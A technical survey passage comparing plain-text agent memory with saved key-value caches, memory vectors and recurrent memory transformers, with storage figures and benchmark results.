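# Latent, compressed-token and learned neural memory as alternatives to plain-text agent memory

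## Text, vectors, caches and weights as places to keep an agent's memory

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, so whatever a user told it yesterday is gone unless a program supplies it again. This hardly matters for a chatbot that answers single questions. But an agent, which is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a file system, a browser or a command line, may work on one project for weeks, and it will repeat last week's mistakes if it has no record of them. Agent memory is the general name for any mechanism that carries information from one session to the next.

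Most agents keep their memory as ordinary text, such as notes, summaries, lists of facts or whole transcripts. A program stores this text and later puts it back into the model's prompt. Researchers have also built memories out of numbers that the model uses directly, such as saved internal states, learned vectors and changed weights. These can save the model from reprocessing the same text, and they may hold detail that a summary drops. However, people can't edit them directly to correct an error such as a wrong date.

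Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the job of a memory as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, reads from its memory $M_t$ with the function $\mathcal{R}$, and picks an action $a_t$, taking its goals $g_t$ into account. The function $\mathcal{U}$ then updates the memory using the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. Updates include appending, merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting. The equations do not require $M$ to be text.

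### The baseline: notes in files

Claude Code, a coding agent, is a current example of plain-text memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session starts with a fresh context window (the tokens, or words and pieces of words, that a model can take into account at once). Users write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and a feature called auto memory lets Claude write its own memories to a folder for each project. The folder holds an index, MEMORY.md, and one topic file per memory. At the start of every conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. It loads a topic file only when Claude opens it.

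The notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections to Claude's work, ongoing projects and decisions, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. Claude omits anything it can work out again from the code. The notes are written in markdown, and the user can edit or delete them. Those with a standard header include the time of their last change.

For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *Memory tool* implements the same idea with view, create, insert, replace, rename and delete commands. The model requests an operation and the developer's application carries it out. The replace command takes an old string and a new one, and returns an error if the old string has no exact match or more than one. After a successful call, the old wording is gone from that file, and anybody can check this. For hosted agents, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*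 adds an audit log, rollback and redaction.

Larger text memories need search. A common design computes a vector for each record and fetches the records whose vectors are closest to the query's. People call such a store a vector database, but it is still a text memory, because the vectors are used only to find records and the text of those records is what goes into the prompt.

With plain-text memory, the model must process every loaded note again in each session, and the notes take up room that the task could use. Whoever writes the notes, usually the model, also has to decide in advance what will matter later. A longer context window helps only to a degree. Du cites findings that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near either end. Du also reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on earlier sessions, completion fell from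 over 80% to roughly 45% when a model with only a long context replaced an agent with an active memory.

### What a transformer computes

The alternatives to plain text all use the parts of a model that turn a prompt into an answer. Nearly all of those parts derive from the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation.

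A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a learned vector of 512 numbers in the original model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original and 80 in a current model with 70 billion weights. Each layer takes one vector per token and outputs a new one, the token's hidden state at that layer. A final step turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

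Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $t$ is a weighted sum of values:

$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the query of a token late in the text matches the key of token 4,000, the value of token 4,000 dominates the sum, however far back it lies. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately. The condition $i \le t$ means that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This is called full attention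 when every earlier token remains available.

Because later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, the keys and values of the text so far never change as the text grows. The program can therefore store them in a key-value cache, or KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the work of answering a request into two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. During decoding, the model generates one token at a time. Each new token attends to the entire cache and adds one key and one value per attention head in every layer.

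A cache saved as a memory depends on the text that came before it. From the second layer up, a token's key and value come from a hidden state that already includes information from earlier tokens, so the same paragraph yields different vectors after a different opening. The serving systems that Li and colleagues describe therefore reuse the cache for the longest identical prefix and compute the rest anew.

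The model's weights are its learned matrices and embeddings, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. A developer who wants to change its behavior with little compute can freeze the weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one and trains only the thin ones.

### Where a memory can sit

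Each stage of this computation offers a place to save something and to put it back later.

| Place | What the system saves | How it takes effect again |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters in a file or database | The model processes it from scratch, as part of the prompt |
| Input vectors | Soft tokens: learned vectors that stand where word embeddings would, but correspond to no word | They enter below the first layer, and the model computes keys and values for them |
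| KV cache or hidden states | Results of earlier processing, layer by layer | Attention consults them directly, with little or no prefill for the saved part |
| Weights | New values in the model's own matrices or in an added module | They act on the tokens that pass through them, with nothing extra in the prompt |

Text is the most portable way to store an agent's memory, because a user can give the same note to another company's model. A saved cache works only with the model whose weights produced it, and an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. A new model release can therefore make a store of latent memories unusable unless someone has kept the material needed to rebuild them.

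*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., December 2025), a survey, sorts agent memory into three forms. Token-level memory consists of discrete units outside the model that people can inspect, change and rearrange. Parametric memory is information stored in the model's original parameters or in auxiliary ones such as adapters. Latent memory is held in internal representations (the KV cache, activations, hidden states and latent embeddings). The survey further divides latent memory by origin. A system may reuse an existing cache unchanged, transform it by pruning or merging entries, or generate new vectors with a trained encoder.

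The division is workable but imprecise in places. Token-level memory includes image and audio units, so plain-text memory is only its largest part. Titans, a design in which a small network attached to the model keeps changing its weights as it reads, is harder to place. Hu and colleagues class it as latent memory because the model works with the vectors that this network outputs. But they also say that they classify memory by its form, not by how a system learns it. Titans carries its memory from one token to the next as a set of weights, so "memory in weights" is the better label.

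Much of the evidence for latent memory also comes from models reading a long text in one pass, and only a smaller part from agents that carry memory from one task to the next. The survey reserves the term "agent memory" for stores that persist and evolve across tasks, and classes cache management and changes to a model's architecture as "LLM memory", outside that scope. Yet its own table of latent methods includes many works of the excluded kind, tested on language modeling or question answering over long documents.

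The latent forms are all "machine-native", a term from *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A single number in a hidden state does not straightforwardly correspond to anything a person could name. Yu and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency, since the model does not have to convert its internal state into words and back. Only experiments can show whether the gain holds when the memory is tested on stored facts.

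### Growing or fixed, kept or replaced

Two further properties cut across the table, and they probably predict what a memory can recall better than its category does.

A KV cache grows with every token, reaching about 9 GiB for 30,000 tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model. A text transcript also grows, but it takes far less space. A fixed-size state stays the same size however much the agent reads. The classic example is the recurrent network, which the transformer displaced. It computes its hidden state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, from the previous state and the current input, so every new token rewrites the same vector. Vaswani and colleagues point out that self-attention connects any two positions in a constant number of steps, while a recurrent layer may need as many steps as there are tokens. A detail from token 4,000 must be preserved through 26,000 rewrites to be usable at token 30,000.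 In exchange, the recurrent network's work per token stays constant. Weights are also a fixed-size state, since an adapter has the same number of them whether it is trained on one session or a thousand.

The difficulty is that the update rule determines what to keep as each token arrives, before any question has been asked, whereas full attention can retrieve what is relevant after the question arrives. Raw capacity is seldom the obstacle, since a random string of 32 letters and digits contains about 190 bits and a single vector of 512 16-bit numbers can in theory hold 8,192.

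Whether a memory keeps its source or replaces it is a separate choice, often determined by the surrounding system. A summary stored beside a transcript helps find things in it, but if the transcript is deleted, only the summary remains. This can happen unintentionally. Claude Code, for example, deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps the memory files, so notes that began as a supplement become the only record.

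Du uses the term "summarization drift" for the loss of information when summaries repeatedly replace their source. In Du's example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day, and after a week its 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of summary. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first round but be gone by the third. The example is an illustration not backed by measurements, though Du says it resembles reported failures of deployed assistants. Du proposes keeping the raw records in an external store alongside the summaries. The same advice applies to vectors and weights, because an agent that still has the source can check a lossy memory against it.

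### One session, three things to remember

In a hypothetical 30,000-token work session with a coding agent, a developer pastes a 32-character access key for a test server near token 4,000 and mentions a preference for one-line commit messages near token 11,000. At token 15,000 the developer and agent settle on SQLite as the database, but at token 26,000, after a load test fails, they switch to PostgreSQL. A new session begins the next day.

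The access key must be recalled exactly, because it won't work if even one of its 32 characters is wrong. A good memory therefore returns the whole key or indicates that it is missing. The worst outcome is a plausible but wrong string. Order numbers, commit hashes and drug doses must also be exact. A real key may not belong in memory at all. Anthropic says that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory files, and advises developers who need a stronger guarantee to strip such data before saving. A sensible note would record where the key is kept instead of the key itself. If the key is saved anyway, the people responsible need a way to find and remove it.

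Researchers measure exact recall with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hide a short string, the needle, in a long text and ask the model to return it, usually at several lengths and positions. A pass shows that the memory kept one item and that the model could retrieve it on request. This result is narrow because the model does not have to combine two facts, and a strange string in bland filler is easier to pick out than a key in a session full of file paths and hashes.

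The exact wording matters much less for the preference, and can be lost entirely as long as the agent writes future commit messages on one line without a reminder. The agent could still apply the preference to every project when the developer meant only one, or keep following it after the developer has changed their mind. The preference contains so little information that a few vectors or a small adapter might store it as well as a sentence would.

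The database decision tests whether a memory can be updated. An agent resuming work tomorrow should build on PostgreSQL and treat SQLite as the earlier choice, ideally with the reason for the switch, so that nobody proposes SQLite again in a month. In a text file, the agent can replace the old entry with one command or keep both entries with their dates. A complete KV cache contains both decisions in their original order, so the model has to work out which one is current every time it reads the cache. A summary written at token 20,000 is wrong by token 26,000 and stays wrong until something revises it. Vectors and weights need a separate operation that weakens the old fact without changing neighboring ones. The needle test doesn't measure whether a memory is current, so a memory can pass by returning "SQLite" and still lead an agent to build on the wrong database.

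## Saving a session's key-value cache and loading it again

The simplest latent memory is the model's KV cache, which the program saves to disk when the 30,000-token session ends. The next day, the program loads the cache and appends the developer's new request, and the model continues without prefilling the transcript again. Nobody has to train anything or decide in advance what to keep.

### Why a restored cache gives the same answer

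Under full attention, a token's key and value in every layer depend only on that token and the ones before it. A question that follows a session of $N$ tokens therefore doesn't change the session's keys and values. If the program loads them from disk, the question's tokens attend to the same $N$ keys and values in the first layer as they would if the model processed everything in one pass, so they leave that layer with the same hidden states. The same is true of each later layer, so the model computes the same probabilities for the next token.

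*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), a proposal for the memory of personal assistants, lists the conditions for continuing a session from a saved key-value cache. The model must have the same weights and apply the same attention masks, which set the tokens each token can attend to. Everything before the question must match token for token, including the system instructions. Positions must continue where the session stopped, so if the cache covers positions 0 to $N-1$, the question starts at $N$. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key by an angle that grows with the position, so the rotation settings must match too. The program must also restore the cache as the model computed it, without rounding or pruning.

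All this holds for exact arithmetic. On real hardware, batch size can change the order of additions, which can change the rounding errors. Kfir and Kfir therefore plan to test whether restored and fresh runs match within a tolerance, but they have not yet done so.

The matching prefix is easy to break by accident. If a program writes today's date in the first line of the prompt, tomorrow's prompt differs from that line on and the cache is useless. Even identical text can yield different tokens, because some tokenizers split a word according to the text around it. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares raw characters for this reason. Reuse is harder with models that mix attention with recurrent layers. A program can cut off an attention cache at any token and continue from there, but *SARIA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recurrent state generally can't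 be rolled back, so the program needs a checkpoint saved at exactly the right place.

### Reuse outside the exact prefix

An agent that searches its memory may put five old passages into one prompt, but only the passage at the start of the prompt can be a prefix. The program could shift the positions of the other four caches and join them, but each passage's vectors would not reflect the passages before it.

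*CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the damage with two passages, one on Lionel Messi's career statistics and one on Cristiano Ronaldo's. The model is asked how many more World Cup goals Messi scored than Ronaldo. It answers correctly after a normal prefill, but rambles and misses the answer when the two caches are computed separately and joined. Joining works better when the passages have little to do with each other, as in a prompt template with fixed slots.

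CacheBlend repairs the joined cache by recomputing the keys and values of a small share of the tokens in each layer, with the preceding passages in view. It keeps the stored vectors for the rest. The system fetches the next layer's cache from storage while the GPU works on the current one, so much of the loading adds no delay. Yao and colleagues find that recomputing under 15% of the tokens is typically enough, which they attribute to most of the attention weight falling on few pairs of tokens. CacheBlend cut the time to the first output token by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 compared with reusing the prefix alone. On question answering, it scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than plain joining on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Positions Are Not Facts* that EPIC, another serving system, also recomputes selected parts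 of reused passages.

For agent memory, *AgentKVShift* (2026) writes the error as a residual in each layer $\ell$:

$$R_K^\ell = K_{\text{fresh}}^\ell - K_{\text{reuse}}^\ell, \qquad R_V^\ell = V_{\text{fresh}}^\ell - V_{\text{reuse}}^\ell$$

The residuals arise because the agent retrieves a memory with a different instruction and history from when it first read the text. They can distort the answer even when the search finds the right passage.

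### How large the file is

The cache holds one key and one value per token, in every layer and for every key-value head:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

Many models let several query heads share one key-value head, and only the key-value heads add to the cache's size. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 3.9 GB for the example session. That is about 29,000 times the size of the transcript, which takes roughly 135 kilobytes on Kfir and Kfir's assumption of 4.5 bytes of text per token.

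| Stored form | Bytes per token | 30,000-token session | One year at 30,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | about 4.5 | 135 KB | 49 MB |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite cache | 31,104 | 0.9 GB | 0.34 TB |
| Qwen2.5-7B cache | 57,344 | 1.7 GB | 0.63 TB |
| Llama-3.1-8B cache | 131,072 | 3.9 GB | 1.44 TB |
| Llama-3.3-70B cache | 327,680 | 9.8 GB | 3.59 TB |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs little space for its saved cache because its attention keeps one compressed vector per token in each layer and derives the keys and values from it. Serving software that saves the expanded keys and values instead of the compressed vector needs almost nine times the space.

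Rounding the cached numbers shrinks the file for any of these models. Shkolnikov stores each number in 4 bits, plus a scale and an offset for every group of 64 numbers, which reduces the file to 28% of its 16-bit size. The Llama session would then take about 1.1 GB. Researchers have also trained much smaller caches to stand in for a document. This method has its own drawbacks and is covered in a later section.

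### KV-LTM: text as the record, the cache as an accelerator

Kfir and Kfir propose keeping both the raw text of every personal assistant session and the KV cache that a fixed "reader" model computes from it. The text is the authoritative record, and the system goes back to it if the cache expires, is damaged or is no longer compatible with the model.

To answer a question, the reader goes through the sessions one at a time. For each session, it restores a working copy of the cache, appends the question with an instruction to answer only from that session, and either writes a short answer with dated quotations or abstains. A separate step then merges these outputs under a fixed length limit. This step can't settle disagreements by majority vote, because an outdated fact may appear in many sessions. If SQLite appears in nine sessions and PostgreSQL only in the latest, the step must choose PostgreSQL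 if that entry is well supported. When a question requires evidence from several sessions at once, the system reprocesses the relevant texts together, because joining their caches would bring back the CacheBlend problem.

The storage estimates in the table's last column come from this proposal and range from 0.34 to 3.6 TB per user per year, compared with about 49 MB for text. They assume 30,000 tokens a day, which is a planning figure rather than measured use. With a Llama-3.1-8B reader, 512 GB would hold a little over four months of cached sessions, and older sessions would be kept only as text.

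Loading the caches also takes time. Kfir and Kfir consider 300 sessions of 2,000 tokens each, about 20 days of use. The caches total 79 GB and take 15.7 seconds to load at an assumed 5 GB per second. If the reader then writes 64 tokens for each session, one session after another at 30 tokens per second, that takes another 640 seconds. Running all 300 in parallel would cut the 640 seconds to about two, given enough hardware. Loading a full year of caches would take 287 seconds before the reader writes anything. The design therefore probably needs a search step to choose the sessions first, which Kfir and Kfir include as an option.

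They did not measure answer quality. Their evaluation plan relies on restored caches being equal to fresh ones, so a tester can run the reader on the plain text of each session and get the answers that valid caches would give. This equality also means that if KV-LTM answered better than a memory of extracted facts, the improvement would come from reading whole sessions, not from the caches. A text system with the same reader and procedure would answer equally well, but more slowly.

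Two comparisons, neither of which used a saved cache, give mixed evidence on whether reading the whole history works better than using a memory system. Kfir and Kfir cite a test of 97 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark, in which GPT-4o scored 0.918 when it read the chat history directly and 0.577 as ChatGPT with its own memory feature. On another version of the benchmark, the company behind Zep, a memory system, reported 71.2% with Zep's retrieval and 60.2% for GPT-4o with the full history of about 115,000 tokens.

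### Caches in working agents

Agent services already reuse caches heavily, mostly within one task. A coding agent calls its model again after every tool result, and each prompt repeats nearly everything in the one before. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the lifecycle*, examined three such workloads, two from production agents at a large cloud provider. A single request took 3 to 127 model calls and accumulated 9,000 to 374,000 prompt tokens. With the model GLM-4.7, the cache for those tokens takes up 3 to 134 GB.

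Fu and colleagues replayed the requests one at a time and found that the model could in principle take 82.8% of its prompt tokens from the cache. Under load, a common storage system called LMCache reached only 28.1%, partly because it kept caches that were no longer useful. When an agent replaces a long history with a summary, the storage layer has no record of the replacement and keeps the history's cache. Such caches filled up to 36.3% of LMCache's space. LMCache also discards whatever has gone unused for longest. This works badly for agents because the newest cache often belongs to an agent that is waiting for a tool to finish, while an older one is about to be needed.

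Fu and colleagues' KVTether passes the agent program's edits to the storage layer. It frees dead cache entries first, then evicts the most recently used ones. Compared with LMCache, it reduced time per request by up to 26.3% and estimated cost per task by 40% on average.

Moving caches to solid-state drives adds capacity but wears out the drives. Li and colleagues calculate that a single GPU running GLM-5.2 at full speed would write 103.7 TB of cache a day if the system saved everything. At that rate, a 4 TB drive with a standard rating would use up its five-year write allowance in about 70 days. They also replayed 350 agent sessions with start times spread over 12 hours. Of the blocks written to the drive, 82.5% were never read back, because ordinary memory had already served most of the reuse. When the same sessions were packed into two hours, the share never read back fell to 44.3%. Their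 system, SARIA, writes a block to the drive only after memory has evicted it repeatedly or when it is exceptionally popular, which cut writes by 57.1 to 58.9%.

Commercial model providers call prefix reuse prompt caching. They keep the cache of a prompt's opening for a limited time and typically charge less for the tokens it covers. When the cache expires, the customer pays full price and waits longer, but loses no information as long as the program still sends the whole text.

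The case for saving caches is stronger on a personal computer, because prefill is so slow there. Shkolnikov ran several agents on a laptop with 24 GB of memory, of which 10.2 GB remained for caches. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, processing a 4,096-token context took 15.7 seconds, while loading its saved cache from disk took 0.58 seconds. At 32,000 tokens, the times were 172 and 1.8 seconds. The saved caches also remain available after a restart.

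Some of the speedup comes from Shkolnikov's server being slow to process text from scratch. It took 10.2 seconds to process 4,000 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, while another server, vllm-mlx, took 4.4 seconds. The 4-bit rounding changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by between −0.7% and +3.0% across three models. Shkolnikov measured this on 512-token windows, and an average over such short windows gives little assurance that a model could still copy a 32-character access key from 26,000 tokens back.

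MemArt comes closer to a memory that an agent can search. It divides past conversations into blocks and stores each block's keys and values, a timestamp and one compressed key that represents the block. For a new question, the model computes query vectors, and the system picks the blocks whose compressed keys match them best. It then arranges these blocks under a common set of positions and loads them into the model as a cache. This description comes from *Bio-MemArt* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026), which adds a check on which user may open which block.

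In a test with 50 questions about long dialogues, Qian and colleagues' version processed 28.57 prompt tokens per question on average, against 18,782 for the full conversation. That number counts only newly processed tokens, since the model still attends to the retrieved blocks. And because MemArt combines blocks outside their original sequence, the exactness argument doesn't cover it. (Other designs build the lookup of stored keys and values into the model itself, which is the subject of the next section.)

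### A memory, or saved computation?

One way to decide whether a saved cache is memory is to delete it and see what the agent has lost. In KV-LTM, in prompt caching, and on Shkolnikov's laptop if the transcripts are kept, the agent loses only time, because the text and the model's weights fully determine the cache and the program can compute it again. These systems therefore keep their memory in the text and use the cache to avoid repeating computation.

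If the program deletes the transcript and keeps only the cache, the cache becomes a memory by any practical standard. It is the only record of the access key, the commit preference and the choice of database, and the model can still answer questions about all of them. But it is hard to maintain, because the only natural way to update a cache is to append to it, while Du's definition of agent memory includes resolving contradictions and deleting.

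Zhou and colleagues tested the effects of revising a cache. In one task, a record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changes the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. The old record therefore contains both an outdated number and a unit that is still needed. Hiding that whole record from attention made all eight models favor the new number more strongly, but six of them gave fewer complete answers because they lost the unit or failed to stop writing. Hiding only the old number preserved every complete answer.

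In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 600 cases with chains of facts, such as who employs the creator of a comic-book character, where an update changes the creator. They asked about both the current and the earlier facts. They either hid the outdated records in the existing cache or deleted them from the text and ran the prefill again.

| Qwen3-32B | Correct on the current state | Correct on the earlier state |
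|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 81.8% | 97.0% |
| Old records hidden | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Old records deleted, cache recomputed | 92.8% | 41.3% |

With the old records hidden, the model still answered most questions about the past. Zhou and colleagues traced this to the tokens after those records, whose keys and values the model had computed while the records were visible. Accuracy on the earlier state fell to 44.8% when they recomputed only these later keys and values and left every position unchanged, but stayed at 82.2% when they kept the keys and values and only moved their positions together.

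In the coding session, a program therefore can't remove SQLite from the cache by dropping the tokens that mention it. The vectors for the 11,000 tokens between the choice of SQLite and the switch to PostgreSQL may hold traces of that choice, as may the vectors for later tokens. These traces help if the developer asks why the project changed databases, but they can also interfere with answers about the project's current state, as the gap between 83.2% and 92.8% suggests.

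### When the model is replaced

A saved cache works only with the exact model that produced it. Shkolnikov notes that even a different rounding of the same weights makes the files unusable. An operator who has kept the text can rebuild the caches. Under Kfir and Kfir's assumptions, one user's sessions come to 10.95 million tokens a year. Rebuilding the caches for that year would take just under 12 hours on Shkolnikov's laptop, at roughly 260 tokens per second, or about 14 minutes on one data-center GPU, at the 12,963 tokens per second that Li and colleagues quote. Fourteen minutes is modest for one user but adds up to considerable computing time for a service with millions.

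Closely related models can sometimes use each other's caches, but the effect on accuracy is unpredictable. Zhou and colleagues tested five pairs. Qwen3-8B dropped from 84.2% to 76.2% correct when it used the cache of its base version, the model before instruction training. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 72.5% to 82.9% with the cache of the older Qwen3.6-27B, but the gain disappeared once they hid the outdated records. Without a conversion step, an operator would have to test each pair of models by checking their answers. An operator who had kept only the caches would still need to run the old model, at least to write out their contents as text.

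## Transformers that look up or carry forward earlier states

Two papers built a memory into the transformer itself. *Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) stored the keys and values of earlier text and let one layer search them, so the store grows with the text. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) trained a model to condense what it had read into a few vectors and pass them forward, which keeps the memory the same size however long the text is.

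Both designs extend Transformer-XL, a 2019 model that reads a long text in segments. It caches the hidden states of each segment so that tokens in the next one can attend to them. Gradients, which training uses to compute weight changes, don't flow back through this cache, so the model is never trained to produce states that will be useful for later segments.

### Memorizing Transformers: searching old keys and values

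The main model in Wu and colleagues' experiments has 12 layers and about 200 million weights. It reads a document in order, 512 tokens at a time. One layer, usually the ninth, has an external memory in addition to ordinary attention.

After each segment, the program appends that layer's keys and values to the memory. If the memory is full, the oldest pairs drop out. To read from it, each attention head compares a token's query with the stored keys and fetches the 32 closest pairs. A softmax over these 32 gives a weighted sum of their values, $V_m$. The head also attends to the recent text as usual, which gives $V_c$, and a gate mixes the two:

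$$V_a = g \odot V_m + (1-g) \odot V_c, \qquad g = \sigma(b_g)$$

The number $b_g$ is learned separately for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. The gate is the same for every token. By the end of training, most heads attended almost exclusively to the external memory.

Stored pairs never change, so the model can still use a detail from token 4,000 at token 30,000 if the search finds it. But the layer gives retrieved pairs no position information. In the example session, it would weigh the passages about SQLite and PostgreSQL by similarity alone, and the model would have to infer which is newer from whatever the lower layers had encoded in the vectors.

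Gradients don't flow into the memory, because that would mean recomputing every stored key and value at each training step. The stored vectors therefore become out of date as the model's weights change during training. Wu and colleagues reduced this mismatch by normalizing keys and queries. They also found that training with a very large memory from the start was sometimes unstable, so for memories of 131,000 tokens or more they trained with a smaller one first.

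Storage and training time grow slowly with the number of stored tokens. A single layer with 8 heads of dimension 128 stores 2,048 numbers per token, or about 123 MB for the 30,000-token session at 2 bytes per number. A training step took 0.2 seconds without the memory, 0.25 seconds with 8,000 stored tokens and 0.6 seconds with 65,000.

Wu and colleagues measured perplexity, where lower is better, on five kinds of long document. These are the results for a model with a 512-token context and a 512-token Transformer-XL cache:

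| Stored tokens | Math papers | Books | Web articles | Code | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 12.34 | 15.38 | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| 8,192 | 2.37 | 11.93 | 14.04 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 65,000 | 2.31 | 11.62 | 14.04 | 1.87 | 2.06 |

Code gained most from the larger memory, which makes sense because a function may be defined many files away from its use. On math papers, perplexity kept falling up to 262,000 stored tokens. Wu and colleagues also tried models of 1 and 8 billion weights, and found that a model with 8,000 stored tokens could match a model with five times as many weights and no memory. An existing 1-billion-weight model could also learn the lookup. After extra training equal to 4% of its original training, it had closed 85% of the gap to a model trained with the memory from the start.

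The gains came mostly from a small share of tokens, especially rare names, citations and function names. In the formal proofs, Wu and colleagues checked ten cases in which the model predicted a lemma's name, and in eight it had retrieved the lemma's body. This is encouraging for recalling something like an access key, but ten examples are weak evidence.

The memory goes stale because the weights that write it are also being trained to read it. *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory* (2023) separates the two jobs in a system called LongMem. A frozen model computes the keys and values and stores them in a memory bank, where they can't go stale. A separate trained network, SideNet, combines the frozen model's hidden states with retrieved key-value pairs to make the final prediction. *Language Modelling Approaches to Adaptive Machine Translation* (2024) gives LongMem's capacity as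 65,000 tokens and notes that this space can hold many worked examples of a task.

### The Recurrent Memory Transformer: passing vectors forward

The Recurrent Memory Transformer, or RMT, leaves the layers of the transformer alone and changes only its input and output. For segment $\tau$, the program places the same $m$ memory vectors, $M_\tau$, before and after the segment's token embeddings $X_\tau$:

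$$[R_\tau,\ Y_\tau,\ W_\tau] = \text{Transformer}([M_\tau,\ X_\tau,\ M_\tau]), \qquad M_{\tau+1} = W_\tau$$

Every token in the segment can read the memory by attending to the copy at the front, but that copy can't attend to the segment because the segment comes after it. The copy at the end can attend to the whole segment, and its output $W_\tau$ becomes the memory for the next segment. $Y_\tau$ holds the outputs for the ordinary tokens.

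Here gradients do flow through the memory, so a bad prediction in segment 5 can lead training to change how the model wrote the memory in segment 4 or earlier. Bulatov and colleagues let gradients pass through up to four previous segments. Going further back improved the predictions markedly, but with larger memories it also made training unstable and exhausted the GPU's memory.

With a fixed segment length, computation grows in proportion to the text and the memory stays the same size. The example session would take 59 passes in segments of 512 tokens. The access key would have to survive about 50 rewrites, compared with 26,000 in a network that rewrites its state at every token.

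Bulatov and colleagues first tested RMT on short synthetic tasks. When they split a 360-token copying task into nine segments, RMT solved it perfectly, while Transformer-XL did no better than a model without memory. With 60 memory vectors, RMT's accuracy began to fall once sequences exceeded 720 tokens. Transformer-XL scored higher than RMT at returning the value paired with a given key once there were five segments.

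On Wikipedia text, a 16-layer model had a perplexity of 29.95 without memory, 25.04 with 10 RMT vectors, and 24.68 with a Transformer-XL cache of 75 tokens. That cache holds a vector for each token in every layer, 1,200 in all, so RMT came close with far less storage. The benefit of adding memory vectors faded beyond about five. RMT also worked when added to existing models. RoBERTa, a pretrained model that reads about 500 tokens at once, improved its F1 score for recognizing extremely partisan news articles from 94.87 to 98.11 when 10 memory vectors let it read four segments.

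### Two million tokens

A year later, in *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT*, Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues (2023) gave 10 memory vectors to BERT, an older pretrained model, and trained it on texts of up to seven segments. They started with one segment and added another whenever the model had mastered the current length. Without this gradual schedule, it didn't learn the task. The trained model still retrieved facts with high accuracy when tested on up to 4,096 segments, about 2 million tokens.

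The task was very easy apart from its length. A text contained a fact such as "Daniel went back to the hallway", and the model had to choose Daniel's location from six rooms. The answer contains about 2.6 bits of information, compared with about 190 bits in the access key. The filler came from a different kind of text, which Bulatov and colleagues acknowledge makes the facts trivial to distinguish from it. The experiment is good evidence that a trained model can leave its memory undisturbed for thousands of segments, but it doesn't show that the memory can hold much.

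RMT had weaker results on less artificial tasks in the same work. In one, a 1.3-billion-weight model read a theorem and a long list of lemmas, then wrote a proof, so it had to remember which lemmas were relevant. RMT improved perplexity, but training on four or more segments brought no further benefit for longer sequences. Bulatov and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly learned to remember the start of a lemma split across two segments. In ordinary language modeling, showing the model the exact preceding text helped more than the memory vectors did, but took more computation. They describe full attention as an upper bound for RMT, since RMT works from compressed information. However, they estimate that at 2 million tokens, a model with 175 billion weights would need 29 times less computation with RMT.

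### ARMT: a memory matrix in every layer

RMT's few vectors limit how many separate facts it can hold. Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*, therefore gave each layer a matrix $A$ that works as a table of keys and values. After each segment, the layer computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from every memory token. It first looks up what the matrix already returns for that key, then writes only the difference:

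$$\bar v_i = \frac{A\,\phi(k_i)}{z^{\top}\phi(k_i)}, \qquad A \leftarrow A + \sum_i \beta_i\,(v_i - \bar v_i)\otimes\phi(k_i)$$

The function $\phi$ transforms the key, $\otimes$ combines two vectors into a matrix, $\beta_i$ sets the strength of the write, and $z$ is a running total of past keys that keeps the output at the right scale. To read, the model computes a query $q_j$ for each token in the next segment and retrieves $A\,\phi(q_j)/(z^{\top}\phi(q_j))$.

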